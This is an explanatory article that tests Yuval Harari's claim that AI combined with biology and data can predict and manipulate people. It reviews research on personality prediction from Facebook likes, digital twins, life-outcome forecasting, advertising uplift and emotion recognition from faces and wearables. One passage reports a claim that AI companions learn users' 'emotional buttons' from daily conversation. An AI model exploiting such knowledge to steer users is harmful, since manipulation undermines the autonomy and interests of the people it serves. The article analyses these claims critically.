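# AI, biotechnology and the manipulation of human behaviour and preferences

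## The claim that AI and biology together make people predictable and controllable

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which used to need human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or holding a conversation. Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and author of the best-seller *Sapiens*, has argued since at least 2018 that governments and companies will use AI, together with growing knowledge of the human body and brain, to predict and manipulate what people feel, choose and want. He calls this "hacking" humans, meaning knowing someone's feelings and motives well enough to predict and steer their choices.

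Harari (2020) listed technological disruption, nuclear war and ecological collapse as the three existential challenges of the century, and he treated the hacking of humans as a large part of technological disruption. The text, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, is a speech to the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland.

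### The formula

In the speech Harari put the argument as an equation:

B × C × D = AHH

In Harari's formula, biological knowledge (B) times computing power (C) times data (D) equals the ability to hack humans (AHH). B is what science knows about how the body and brain produce feelings and decisions. C is the machines, and in Harari's usage also the AI, that find patterns in large sets of records. D is the records themselves, such as what a particular person searched for, bought and visited, their medical history and, in future, readings from sensors on or inside the body.

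Harari described the parts of the equation before he presented it. In September 2018 he told *National Geographic* about a better understanding of the human animal, the computing power to make sense of it, and the data people gather about themselves (Worrall 2018, *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*). A month later, in his *Atlantic* essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) wrote that "infotech" and "biotech" together would erode human agency and might end up "subverting human desires". The equation had appeared by April 2019, when he held a public conversation with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li at Stanford University. Nicholas Thompson, then the editor of *WIRED*, moderated the conversation and gives the transcript in *Will AI Enhance or Hack Humanity?* In it, Harari complained that the excitement about AI and computers covers only half the story, and that the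 other half is brain science and biology.

Nobody has units for B or AHH, so the equation is a claim about how the factors combine. Because Harari multiplies them, a factor close to zero greatly reduces the product. In his account, the Gestapo and the KGB wanted to hack whole populations but never managed it because they lacked the biological knowledge, the computing power and data on enough people. The multiplication also implies that a society can protect itself by limiting any one factor. In the Stanford conversation, Harari chose data, arguing that research in biology and computer science will not stop.

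Multiplying the factors also lets one make up for another, which is less helpful to Harari's argument. Twice the data, for example, offsets half the biological knowledge. A company that knows almost no neuroscience but holds billions of records could then hack people rather well. Harari's own examples suggest this. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, a 2018 interview, he said that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data, "hacked humans" by learning their existing fears and biases. It didn't need brain scans to do this. 凤凰网's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), a Chinese report on a podcast by *The Economist*, contains a newer version of the claim that also involves no biology, in which AI companions learn a user's "emotional buttons" from hours of daily talk.

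Yet at Stanford he told Li that real hacking begins when AI researchers and biologists start working together and collect data "directly from our hearts and from our brains". These positions conflict if biology is a true factor in the product. Perhaps B includes whatever software learns implicitly about human nature from behaviour, but then B is no longer separate from C and D. His examples best fit the view that biology would make hacking more powerful but isn't necessary for it, which a sum would express better than a product.

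### How well the hacker must know the person

Harari does not think anyone will ever predict people perfectly. At Stanford he agreed with Li that AI was weaker than many imagined, but argued that it only needs to know people better than they know themselves. He considers this fairly easy, because most people know themselves badly and make large mistakes about money, careers and love. Part of his evidence is that he did not realise he was gay until he was 21, although he says the signs should have been obvious at 15. He believes even a very stupid AI would have noticed.

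"I'm not so sure," Li answered. The anecdote is good evidence that a person can miss something major about himself, but it doesn't show whether software would have caught it, or how many other teenagers the same software would have labelled wrongly.

The lower bar is still much more plausible than perfect knowledge. But Harari set it to explain why people will hand decisions over to an algorithm (a set of rules that a computer carries out) once its advice is a little less terrible than their own judgement. Manipulation is different, because knowing someone better than they know themselves is neither strictly required for steering them nor enough to do it. A salesman who has spotted one weakness in a customer can use it while knowing far less about her than she does. A friend may see clearly that a man is in the wrong job and still be unable to talk him out of it.

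Li had two larger objections. She thought the conversation assumed an AI far beyond anything in existence, and she warned against hype. Stanford HAI's *The Historian and The Technologist* (2019), an account of the evening by the institute that Li co-directed, placed the abilities that worried Harari decades or even centuries away. She also thought he was imagining a world that contained only the powerful AI and its owners, with no laws, rival institutions or moral codes to restrain them. AI has become far more capable since then, which weakens her first objection but not her second. Even the first keeps some force, because general ability is not the same as knowledge of a particular person.

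### Selling, elections and dictatorship

In the *Atlantic* essay, Harari imagines bots that press people's emotional buttons "better than our mother does" and use this skill to sell them a car, a politician or an ideology. In the *Nautilus* interview, he gives an example about elections. Someone shows a voter who is biased against immigrants a fake story about a crime by an immigrant. The voter's neighbour, who favours immigration and thinks its opponents are fascists, gets a fake story about right-wing fanatics who kill immigrants. Each believes the story that fits their views. If somebody could do this reliably, cheaply and to everyone, Harari wrote, people would still vote but the public would no longer control the outcome.

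The dictatorship Harari describes is a future North Korea whose citizens must wear bracelets that measure their bodily responses to the leader. The state only has to detect anger and send the angry to labour camps; it does not have to manipulate anybody's feelings. His Davos speech also describes a "data colony", a country where somebody abroad knows every politician's and judge's sexual escapades, mental weaknesses and corrupt dealings. Blackmail would be enough to control such a country, and it requires plenty of data but hardly any biological knowledge.

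### Predicting a choice, changing a choice, changing a want

These cases suggest that "hacking" covers several abilities, which Harari tends to treat as one. In Davos he said in a single sentence that a system that understands people better than they understand themselves can predict their decisions, manipulate those decisions and finally make those decisions for them.

Predicting a choice means estimating how likely someone is to make it. A supermarket may forecast very accurately that a woman will buy milk on Friday, but the forecast doesn't give it control over her, since she would have bought the milk anyway.

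An advertisement's effect on a customer's choice, called its uplift, is her chance of buying the product if she sees the advertisement minus her chance of buying it if she doesn't. Suppose one customer has a 90% chance of buying either way, while another's chance rises from 2% to 5% if she sees the advertisement. A forecast of who is likely to buy would pick out the first customer, but the advertisement affects only the second.

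Changing a person's preferences, meaning what they want or would choose, goes further than changing what they do. A shop that moves chocolate next to the till sells more of it without changing its customers' tastes. A drug that dulls appetite changes what a person wants, and a year of increasingly angry political videos may do the same if the viewer ends up seeking out anger on his own. The sign of a changed preference is that it lasts and shows up in places the influencer does not control.

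Each ability needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can establish prediction by testing forecasts on new people. Showing uplift requires an experiment that randomly assigns who receives the influence. Showing a change in preference also requires following people after the influence has stopped, which few studies do. Success at prediction is therefore weak evidence of the other two abilities, though writers on this subject often treat it as strong evidence.

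### Two kinds of biotechnology and three kinds of software

The argument needs a broad definition of biotechnology, one that includes both tools that measure the body and brain, such as sensors, brain scanners and genetic tests, and tools that alter them, such as drugs, electrical stimulation and implants. UNESCO's material on the ethics of neurotechnology gives examples of both. Some headbands measure the brain's electrical activity through electroencephalography (EEG), while implants for deep brain stimulation act on the nervous system more directly. The two groups overlap, since some headbands can also influence brain activity, for instance to regulate sleep.

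Harari's formula is about reading people. Biological knowledge matters in it because it lets a system infer feelings from a pulse or a brain signal. In the *Nautilus* interview, he imagines a system that rates a person's anger at 6.8 on a scale of 1 to 10. Tools that alter people work differently, since a drug can change what people want without anyone predicting anything about them. Evidence that such drugs exist therefore does not support the formula, and the drugs are no safer if brain-reading works badly.

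A recommendation system chooses which items to show each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Harari's examples are Netflix, which suggests what to watch, and Amazon, which suggests what to buy. A language model is software that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. After further training it can converse, advise and argue, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive abilities. The hacking argument does not require it, and Harari stressed in Davos that he was talking about "far more primitive AI". His emphasis has shifted lately. In *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), he insists that AI is an agent and not a tool, and in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he speaks against the race to superintelligence.

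### Surveillance capitalism: a parallel argument without biology

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, reached a similar conclusion from economics. She calls the problem surveillance capitalism. In the Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), she defines it as the one-sided claiming of private human experience as free raw material, which companies turn into data and then into forecasts of behaviour to sell to other businesses.

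Zuboff (2019) dates the invention of surveillance capitalism to 2001, when investors were pressing Google for revenue after the dot-com crash. Google held more records of users' searches than it needed to improve its search engine, and it began to use the surplus to match advertisements to people. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. On Zuboff's account, competition then drove firms to seek more data, because more data made better forecasts, and later more varied data, from cars, homes and bodies as well as screens. Eventually they found that the surest way to predict behaviour was to intervene and shape it.

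Her evidence for this last step is thinner than her account of the motive. Some of it comes from people in the business, such as the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who told her that his methods made "five percent of people" do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. Zuboff reports no experiment to support his claim. Another of her examples, an insurer that shuts down a driver's car engine when a payment is late, involves no psychology.

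Zuboff differs most from Harari on whether manipulating people requires understanding them. Harari's hacker knows the victim's deepest fears and hopes, whereas the companies Zuboff describes are "radically indifferent to our meanings and motives". They record what people do, try something, and keep whatever works. A racing pulse is useful to them as one more signal that correlates with buying. If she is right, poor progress in brain science offers little protection against manipulation.

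### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument that Harari made famous has five premises.

1. **Feelings and choices arise from biological processes regular enough to model.** This is false if they depend so much on chance, or on details too fine to measure, that no model can do much better than a rough average.
2. **With enough biology, computing power and data, an outsider can predict them better than the person can.** This is false if the accuracy of forecasts levels off below people's knowledge of themselves, however much data comes in.
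3. **Whoever can predict feelings and choices can change them.** This is false if forecasts are accurate and yet people who receive the influence go on to behave like those who don't.
4. **Companies and governments have the motive and the reach to do this to millions.** This is false if steering people costs more than it brings in, or if law and competition keep the necessary data and channels out of any one organisation's hands.
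5. **The result wrongs people and undermines markets and democracy, even if AI never becomes superintelligent.** This is false if the influence turns out to be no worse in kind or degree than the advertising and campaigning that free societies already live with.

Harari defends the first premise at the greatest length. He calls free will a myth, but the premise does not depend on that, because a free choice can still be predictable. He barely defends the third premise. In Davos he moved from prediction to manipulation within one sentence, as though being able to predict people meant being able to manipulate them. Zuboff's version does not need the biology in the first two premises, because a firm that tests many messages and keeps the successful ones may change behaviour that it could not have forecast. Her version still needs some form of the third premise, since a company that cannot change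 what people do can sell only forecasts.

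## Predicting people from what they do

To argue for the first premise, Harari relies on a slogan from his book *Homo Deus*, that organisms are algorithms. He means that a feeling such as fear or attraction is the result of a calculation that evolution produced and the body's chemistry carries out. Anybody who had the same inputs and knew the rules could then do the same calculation, and might get the answer before the person did. In the book he attributes this view to people he calls Dataists, but adds that it "has already conquered most of the scientific establishment".

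The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan disputes both the slogan and the claim about scientists. In *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022), she followed Harari's footnote to four books, three of them by people who are not scientists. She objects mainly on biological grounds, because a brain sits in a body, and the body in a world that living things keep changing. A beaver that dams a stream, for example, creates a lake that other animals must live with. She concludes that it is close to impossible to predict social behaviour accurately, including whom people will love, how well they will do in a job and whether they will commit a crime.

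She may be right that people aren't algorithms, but it doesn't follow that they are unpredictable. A river isn't an algorithm either, and hydrologists forecast floods. The first premise needs behaviour to be only partly regular, not strictly determined. A car insurer doesn't know which of its young drivers will crash, yet it makes money from knowing that young drivers crash more often than older ones. Determinism wouldn't even be enough, since a thrown die obeys the laws of physics and nobody at the table can predict how it will land. How regular behaviour is depends on what someone is trying to predict and how far ahead.

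### Facebook likes

The best-known evidence comes from Facebook likes, the clicks with which users publicly approve of a band, a brand or a slogan. For *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the likes of 58,466 American volunteers. They reduced 55,814 different likes to 100 patterns of likes that tend to go together, then fitted a standard regression to predict each trait from these patterns. They tested the predictions on users they had left out of the fitting.

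The model distinguished African Americans from white Americans with a score of 95%, men from women with 93%, gay men from straight men with 88%, and Democrats from Republicans with 85%. Its lowest score was 60%, for predicting whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21. Few of the clues were obvious. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and one of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking curly fries.

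These percentages are AUC ("area under the curve") scores, which are easy to misread. An AUC of 88% means that if someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random, the model will rate the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%. But every such pair includes one gay man, while only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay.

Suppose somebody uses the model to label 10,000 such men. An AUC of 88% is compatible with a cut-off that catches 80% of the gay men and wrongly flags 20% of the straight ones. The model then flags 344 of the 430 gay men and 1,914 of the 9,570 straight men, so the chance that a flagged man is gay is

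344 / (344 + 1,914) ≈ 15%

Labelling every man straight would be correct far more often than these predictions are. Still, a man flagged as gay is about three and a half times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random. That is accurate enough for an advertiser, or for a persecutor who doesn't mind mistakes. Kosinski and colleagues warned that even incorrect predictions could threaten someone's freedom or life.

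Harari believes that a very stupid AI would have noticed he was gay when he was 15. But at this cut-off, the model would flag five or six straight men as gay for every gay man it flagged. The study also couldn't have tested a case like his, because the researchers took their labels from the "interested in" field of users' profiles. If a man who hadn't yet realised he was gay entered "women", the researchers would have counted him as straight and treated a correct guess as an error.

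For traits that come in degrees, the researchers reported a correlation, r, which is 0 when predictions have no linear relation to the true scores and 1 when that relation is perfect. Squaring r gives roughly the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for. The correlation was 0.43 for openness (curiosity and a taste for new things), or about 18% of the differences, but only 0.17 for satisfaction with life, or 3%. Later studies found similar correlations. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported up to 0.43 for income.

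In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared the computer's personality judgments with those of people who knew the users. Their 86,220 volunteers had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *computer based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, gives a correlation of 0.56 for the computer, higher than for the users' Facebook friends. According to The Stanford Daily's *Researchers find computers are better predictors of personality than friends, family*, the computer needed 10 likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had 277, so a spouse was still about as accurate as the computer.

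"More accurate" here meant closer to the user's own answers. The study shows that software can predict someone's self-description better than a colleague can. Because the study used that self-description as the standard, it can't show that software judges people more accurately than they judge themselves.

### Essays and experiments

Language models can predict people's traits from their ordinary writing. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education, and did about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* reports that a model's ratings of personal qualities in application essays correlated with admission officers' ratings at 0.60, while the officers' ratings correlated with one another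 at only 0.28. The officers were judging essays, though, so their agreement with a model doesn't prove that an applicant has the quality.

Personality seems harder to infer from text. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can fill in a personality questionnaire as the writer of a text would. Many models gave answers close to those of people in general. Only GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was fairly convincing, and only in part. Most people are near the average, so a model that always guesses the average will have a low error without having learned anything about the writer.

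Other researchers have trained models on choices directly. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama that was trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers left a tenth of the participants out of the training and used them to test the model. Given one of these participants' transcripts up to a particular choice, Centaur assigned probabilities to what the person would do next. In all but one experiment, it predicted choices better than the specialised theories that psychologists use. Its average score corresponds to giving the choice the person made a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised theories and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also predicted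 people's choices better than Llama did in kinds of experiment that were missing from its training, such as logic problems.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, pointed out that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. In one of their tests, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and halfway through the better machine becomes the worse one. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts most of a sensible player's choices and misses mainly the switch, but when it plays by itself it gets stuck on the wrong machine. Centaur, playing by itself, switched only weakly, and in some runs never. Binz and colleagues had run similar tests and reported human-like play, even on a game where Namazova and colleagues found the opposite, so the question is unsettled. It matters more for psychology than for Harari's argument,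 because a platform that watches its users all the time can correct its predictions after every tap and rarely has to simulate a long series of choices.

Computing power, the C in Harari's formula, seems to improve predictions little once the task is familiar. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained models of many sizes on the same experiments. Models less than a hundredth the size of Centaur could match it on new participants, and each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. When the researchers blanked out what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, accuracy fell below chance, so the models weren't just continuing runs of past choices. Oh and Gobet take the plateau in accuracy as an estimate of how predictable these choices are, but allow that the training method may be the limit. In unfamiliar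 experiments accuracy did not plateau, and larger models still did clearly better.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled data on 208,021 participants and told language models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, plus any available diagnoses and questionnaire answers. These details made almost no difference to how well the models predicted what that person would do. In these experiments, a record of what the person had just done improved predictions far more.

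### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that is given a great deal of information about one person and then answers questions as that person would. Companies already sell digital twins as a replacement for market research.

The strongest favourable result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, updated November 2026). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played five games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with someone else. Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, then answered in their place, without seeing their answers to the questions it had to predict. Two weeks later the participants repeated the surveys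 and games, which shows how consistent their own answers were.

| Basis of the guess | Survey answers matched | Average error in the money games (0 to 1, lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The group's most common answer, or its average | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

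On the survey, the twins closed about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy between a demographic stereotype and the person's own consistency. In the games, even with all that information, they predicted no better than guessing the average.

Many reports on twins give higher figures, often around 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that the figures are higher because these reports divide the rate at which a twin's answers match the person's by the rate at which the person repeats their own answers. On that scale, Park and colleagues' best-informed Claude twins reach 92%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone reaches 75%.

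Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much weaker result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. Twins scored 0.748 for how close their answers came to the real ones, compared with 0.746 for demographic details alone and 0.629 for random answers. Twins were somewhat better at ranking people against each other, with an average correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic details. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't beat the best of these results.

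The questions probably explain much of the difference, though Park and colleagues also had a newer model. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, on which many people have settled views that come up in a long interview. Peng and colleagues often asked about things their participants had never considered, as an advertiser with a new product must. Twins are more useful for predicting groups. Using a Dutch survey panel, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* that twins improved the match to the spread of answers in a group but remained limited for individuals. That limitation may not matter to a campaign that only wants to know which slogan a district prefers.

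### Life outcomes

Narayanan's examples were love, work and crime, which take years to play out. Sociologists tested predictions over that kind of timespan in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including their school grades, from 12,942 pieces of information collected between birth and age nine. The best model for grades had an R² of 0.19 (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). A model that predicts the average for every child has an R² of 0, and a model that is always exactly right has an R² of 1.

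The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues therefore predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, 2026). Most outcomes were still not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure typically did little better than an extremely simple one.

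*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the Challenge's results as sobering. Yet the correlation of 0.43 for openness, one of the Facebook study's successes, is only about 0.18 when squared to put it on the same scale. Researchers in the two fields found similar amounts of predictability and differed mainly in how much they had hoped to find.

Lundberg and colleagues split the error of any such prediction into two parts:

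E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y is the child's grade, X is everything in the data about the child, and f(X) is the model's prediction. The first term on the right measures how much grades differ among children with identical records. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no algorithm can remove it without different data or a different task. The second term, learning error, measures how far the prediction is from the true average grade for such children. Better methods and more cases reduce it.

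To see where the irreducible error comes from, they interviewed 40 of the families. A girl they call Bella had a happy, stable childhood until her father died, after the last measurement. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. That was because he was attending an online school from the basement that term and played video games there. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered.

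Knowing more facts about each child can shrink the first term by telling apart children who used to look identical, but it also leaves more combinations to learn from the same number of children. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. The Challenge had data on only a few thousand families, and *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists small samples among the possible explanations for the Challenge's poor results, along with gaps in scientific understanding and inherent unpredictability.

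A technology company has vastly more users than that and is usually predicting something much closer. A father can die within six years, whereas a user will choose the next video within seconds, and a wrong guess about that choice immediately provides new data. The Challenge is therefore evidence against Harari's idea of algorithms that choose careers and spouses, and supports Narayanan on that point, but it is much weaker evidence about the use of prediction to sell things.

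### Why a perfect forecast may sell nothing

Selling also requires uplift, and even an excellent forecast doesn't guarantee any.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 regular customers, and 200 of them are going to buy its coffee this month. A model picks 200 likely buyers and is right about 196. The shop sends an advertisement to the 200 people the model picked, at a dollar each, and 196 buy coffee. The marketing manager reports that 98% of the people who got the advertisement bought coffee.

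But these are people who buy coffee every month. Without the advertisement, the same 196 would have bought it:

uplift = 196/200 − 196/200 = 0

The shop has spent $200 and sold no extra coffee. Of the other 800 customers, 40 would have bought a bag if they had seen the advertisement. The model correctly ranked them as unlikely buyers, because they don't buy without an advertisement, and a better forecast would have ranked them even lower.

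The shop has to withhold the advertisement from some customers at random to discover this. If it splits the 200 likely buyers in half, about 98 of the 100 customers in each half will buy. Uplift is also harder to learn than a forecast. The shop can check a forecast against what each customer does, but it never sees the same customer in the same month with and without the advertisement, so it has to estimate the difference from other people. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that prediction alone can be a poor way to reason about the effects of hypothetical actions.

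A company can estimate uplift, the change in behaviour that a message causes, from behavioural data if some of the data comes from experiments that randomly vary what users see. Knowing users' personalities doesn't replace these experiments. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that insurers might emphasise security to anxious customers, but they didn't test whether that would sell more insurance.

### Knowing people better than they know themselves

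Whether any algorithm has cleared Harari's bar for the second premise depends on what it is supposed to know about people.

The Facebook studies can't show whether a computer judges people's personalities better than they do themselves, because they scored the computer against self-descriptions. Likes came closest on openness, where they predicted a person's test score almost as well (a correlation of 0.43) as the same person's score on another occasion did (0.50). For opinions, people are still ahead. Their answers two weeks apart matched 79.5% of the time in Park and colleagues' study, compared with 72.8% for the best-informed Claude twins. People therefore contradicted themselves on about a fifth of the questions within two weeks, so on some subjects they may have no firm opinion to predict.

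People seem to know themselves least well in how they behave. Participants told the interviewer about their lives and values for two hours, and none of it helped to predict how they would divide money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves but not how they act when money and reputation are at stake. The predictions also failed partly because the model played the games too rationally. But the participants' own choices in the games two weeks apart correlated at 0.90, so they had stable habits that their accounts of themselves did not convey. A company could learn such habits by watching what people do, without asking them anything.

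That is decent, though indirect, support for Harari. A direct test would have people forecast their own purchases or hours online, have software forecast the same things, and compare both with what happened. The software would probably predict routine behaviour better, because a shop's records of last year are more complete than a customer's memory. The customer would predict better whenever she knew something that was missing from the records, such as that she had resigned that morning and would stop buying lunch at the café next to her office.

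## Reading emotions and dispositions from the body

A shop's records would not show that a customer had resigned from her job that morning, but a sensor on her wrist might show that she was agitated. Bodily data could matter even more where people have reasons to hide their feelings. A North Korean who hates the leader still claps at the parade, so his recorded behaviour looks like everyone else's. The biometric bracelet Harari imagines is meant to tell him apart by measuring his body's responses.

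The physicist Marcelo Gleiser heard an earlier version of this argument. In *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship* (Gleiser 2018), he says the bracelet would read pulse, blood pressure, sweat and pupil size, and describes it as "kind of a lie-detector on steroids". He objects that every instrument has limited precision and that tracking some 85 billion neurons seems highly implausible, but he grants that governments and companies could do a lot of damage with much less detail.

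### How software infers an emotion

To build emotion recognition software, researchers first label recordings of faces, voices or pulses with words such as "angry" or "calm". They then train a classifier, a program that learns which features of a recording go with which label. The trained classifier predicts the labels of new recordings.

To read emotions from faces, developers usually take a neural network that can already find landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, and train it further on photographs that are each labelled with one of a few emotions. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) reports accuracies of up to 96.8% for such systems. But they learn from extreme, textbook expressions, which people rarely make in ordinary life. Software that reads emotions from voices uses the sound, the words or both.

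Many smartwatches measure heart rate by shining light into the skin and detecting how much comes back, which varies with each pulse of blood. Some wristbands also measure skin conductance, which rises with sweat. The sweat glands respond only to the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. According to *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals*, skin conductance therefore mainly reflects general arousal and does little to distinguish one emotion from another. Many researchers place feelings on two scales, arousal (from calm to excited) and valence (from unpleasant to pleasant), instead of naming emotions.

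The emotion labels are a weak point. Nobody can measure anger directly, so researchers ask the person, ask an onlooker, or assume that a funny film amuses everyone who watches it. Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026), in *Take it Personally*, warn that the last method often produces models that recognise the film rather than the feeling. A model that matches onlookers' labels may also miss how the person feels. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) describes a model that watched people working with a robot and put their emotions into words. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.86 to those of outside observers, but only 0.69 to what the people themselves reported in a second study.

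### Whether each emotion has its own signs

Psychologists disagree about how much the body reveals about emotion. Basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman made famous, holds that a few emotions, including anger, fear and happiness, each have a characteristic facial expression that people everywhere produce when they feel it. If the theory is right, software could in principle identify those emotions from images of a face.

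Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings in 2019 and concluded that facial movements are neither reliable nor specific enough to reveal what someone is feeling. A scowl would be a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowled, and a specific one if people rarely scowled for other reasons. Barrett told the Waisman Center (2019) that people scowl on average about 25% of the time when they are angry. The rest of the time they are angry, they cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. People also scowl when concentrating.

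Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of six emotions and found even lower figures. People showed the full predicted expression in 13% of cases, or 23% counting partial expressions. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was 0.30.

A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The link between emotions and the predicted facial signals is 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in social psychology and personality research. The reply also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies from their main analyses if they compared the same person at different moments. Those studies are relevant to wearables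 because a device can compare its wearer's signals over time.

The two sides disagree less about the data than about what counts as a strong link. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings affect faces, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation in expression, so an expression is a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, likewise call the link real but weak and variable. People can also control their faces, for instance by smiling to hide anger at a boss.

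Defenders of basic emotion theory have revised it. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and also look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch. Recent evidence fits this more modest version. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) filmed 163 Dutch speakers telling stories about times they had felt 22 positive emotions. Nine of the emotions had a distinct facial pattern, such as raised cheeks and closed eyes for sexual desire, while five, including admiration, had no specific facial movement. The participants picked the few seconds when they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly, so ordinary moments would probably be harder to read. Even professional actors varied a lot. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions,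 when portraying emotional states*, they portrayed 13 emotions, but only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

Culture seems a smaller obstacle. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* finds that spontaneous expressions are fairly consistent across cultures, although East Asians tended to tone theirs down.

Researchers have a similar dispute about the rest of the body. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites a review of 134 studies by Sylvia Kreibig, who found that anger changed most bodily measures in a consistent direction. For example, the heart beat faster and more evenly, and diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading) rose, though systolic pressure, the upper number, varied. Barrett and her colleagues reply that such patterns aren't consistent from study to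 study, and that blood pressure also rises in other emotions. The dispute matters for the bracelet because the "telltale signs of anger" that Harari gives are higher blood pressure and more activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion.

### Tests on new people in daily life

High accuracy with one wearable device may not carry over to another. *An ensemble deep learning framework for emotion recognition through wearable devices* reports 99% accuracy for nine emotions with a Samsung smartwatch, but only about 50% with the Empatica E4 wristband. For sadness and awe, the E4 scores are what a program would get by always giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

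Very high accuracy figures can come from the way researchers divide their data. If they cut each person's recording into short pieces and assign these at random to the training and test sets, nearly identical pieces end up in both. The program can then do well by recognising the recording. *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* mentions a stress model with more than 98% accuracy whose performance collapsed when other researchers, Hughes and Zhang, kept each person's data entirely in one set or the other.

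Accuracy is much lower in tests on new people in daily life. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Transformer-Driven Affective State Recognition from Wearable Physiological Data in Everyday Contexts*, used data from 88 people who wore a wristband for five days and answered questions about their mood at random moments. When tested on people outside the training data, their model correctly told a mainly positive mood from a mainly negative one 71.5% of the time. That was the best result from nine settings they tried, so it probably overstates the model's accuracy a little. Always guessing "negative" would have been right 55% of the time. Heart rate alone gave 65% accuracy, and the wearer's movements alone, which are arguably behaviour more than biology, gave 59%.

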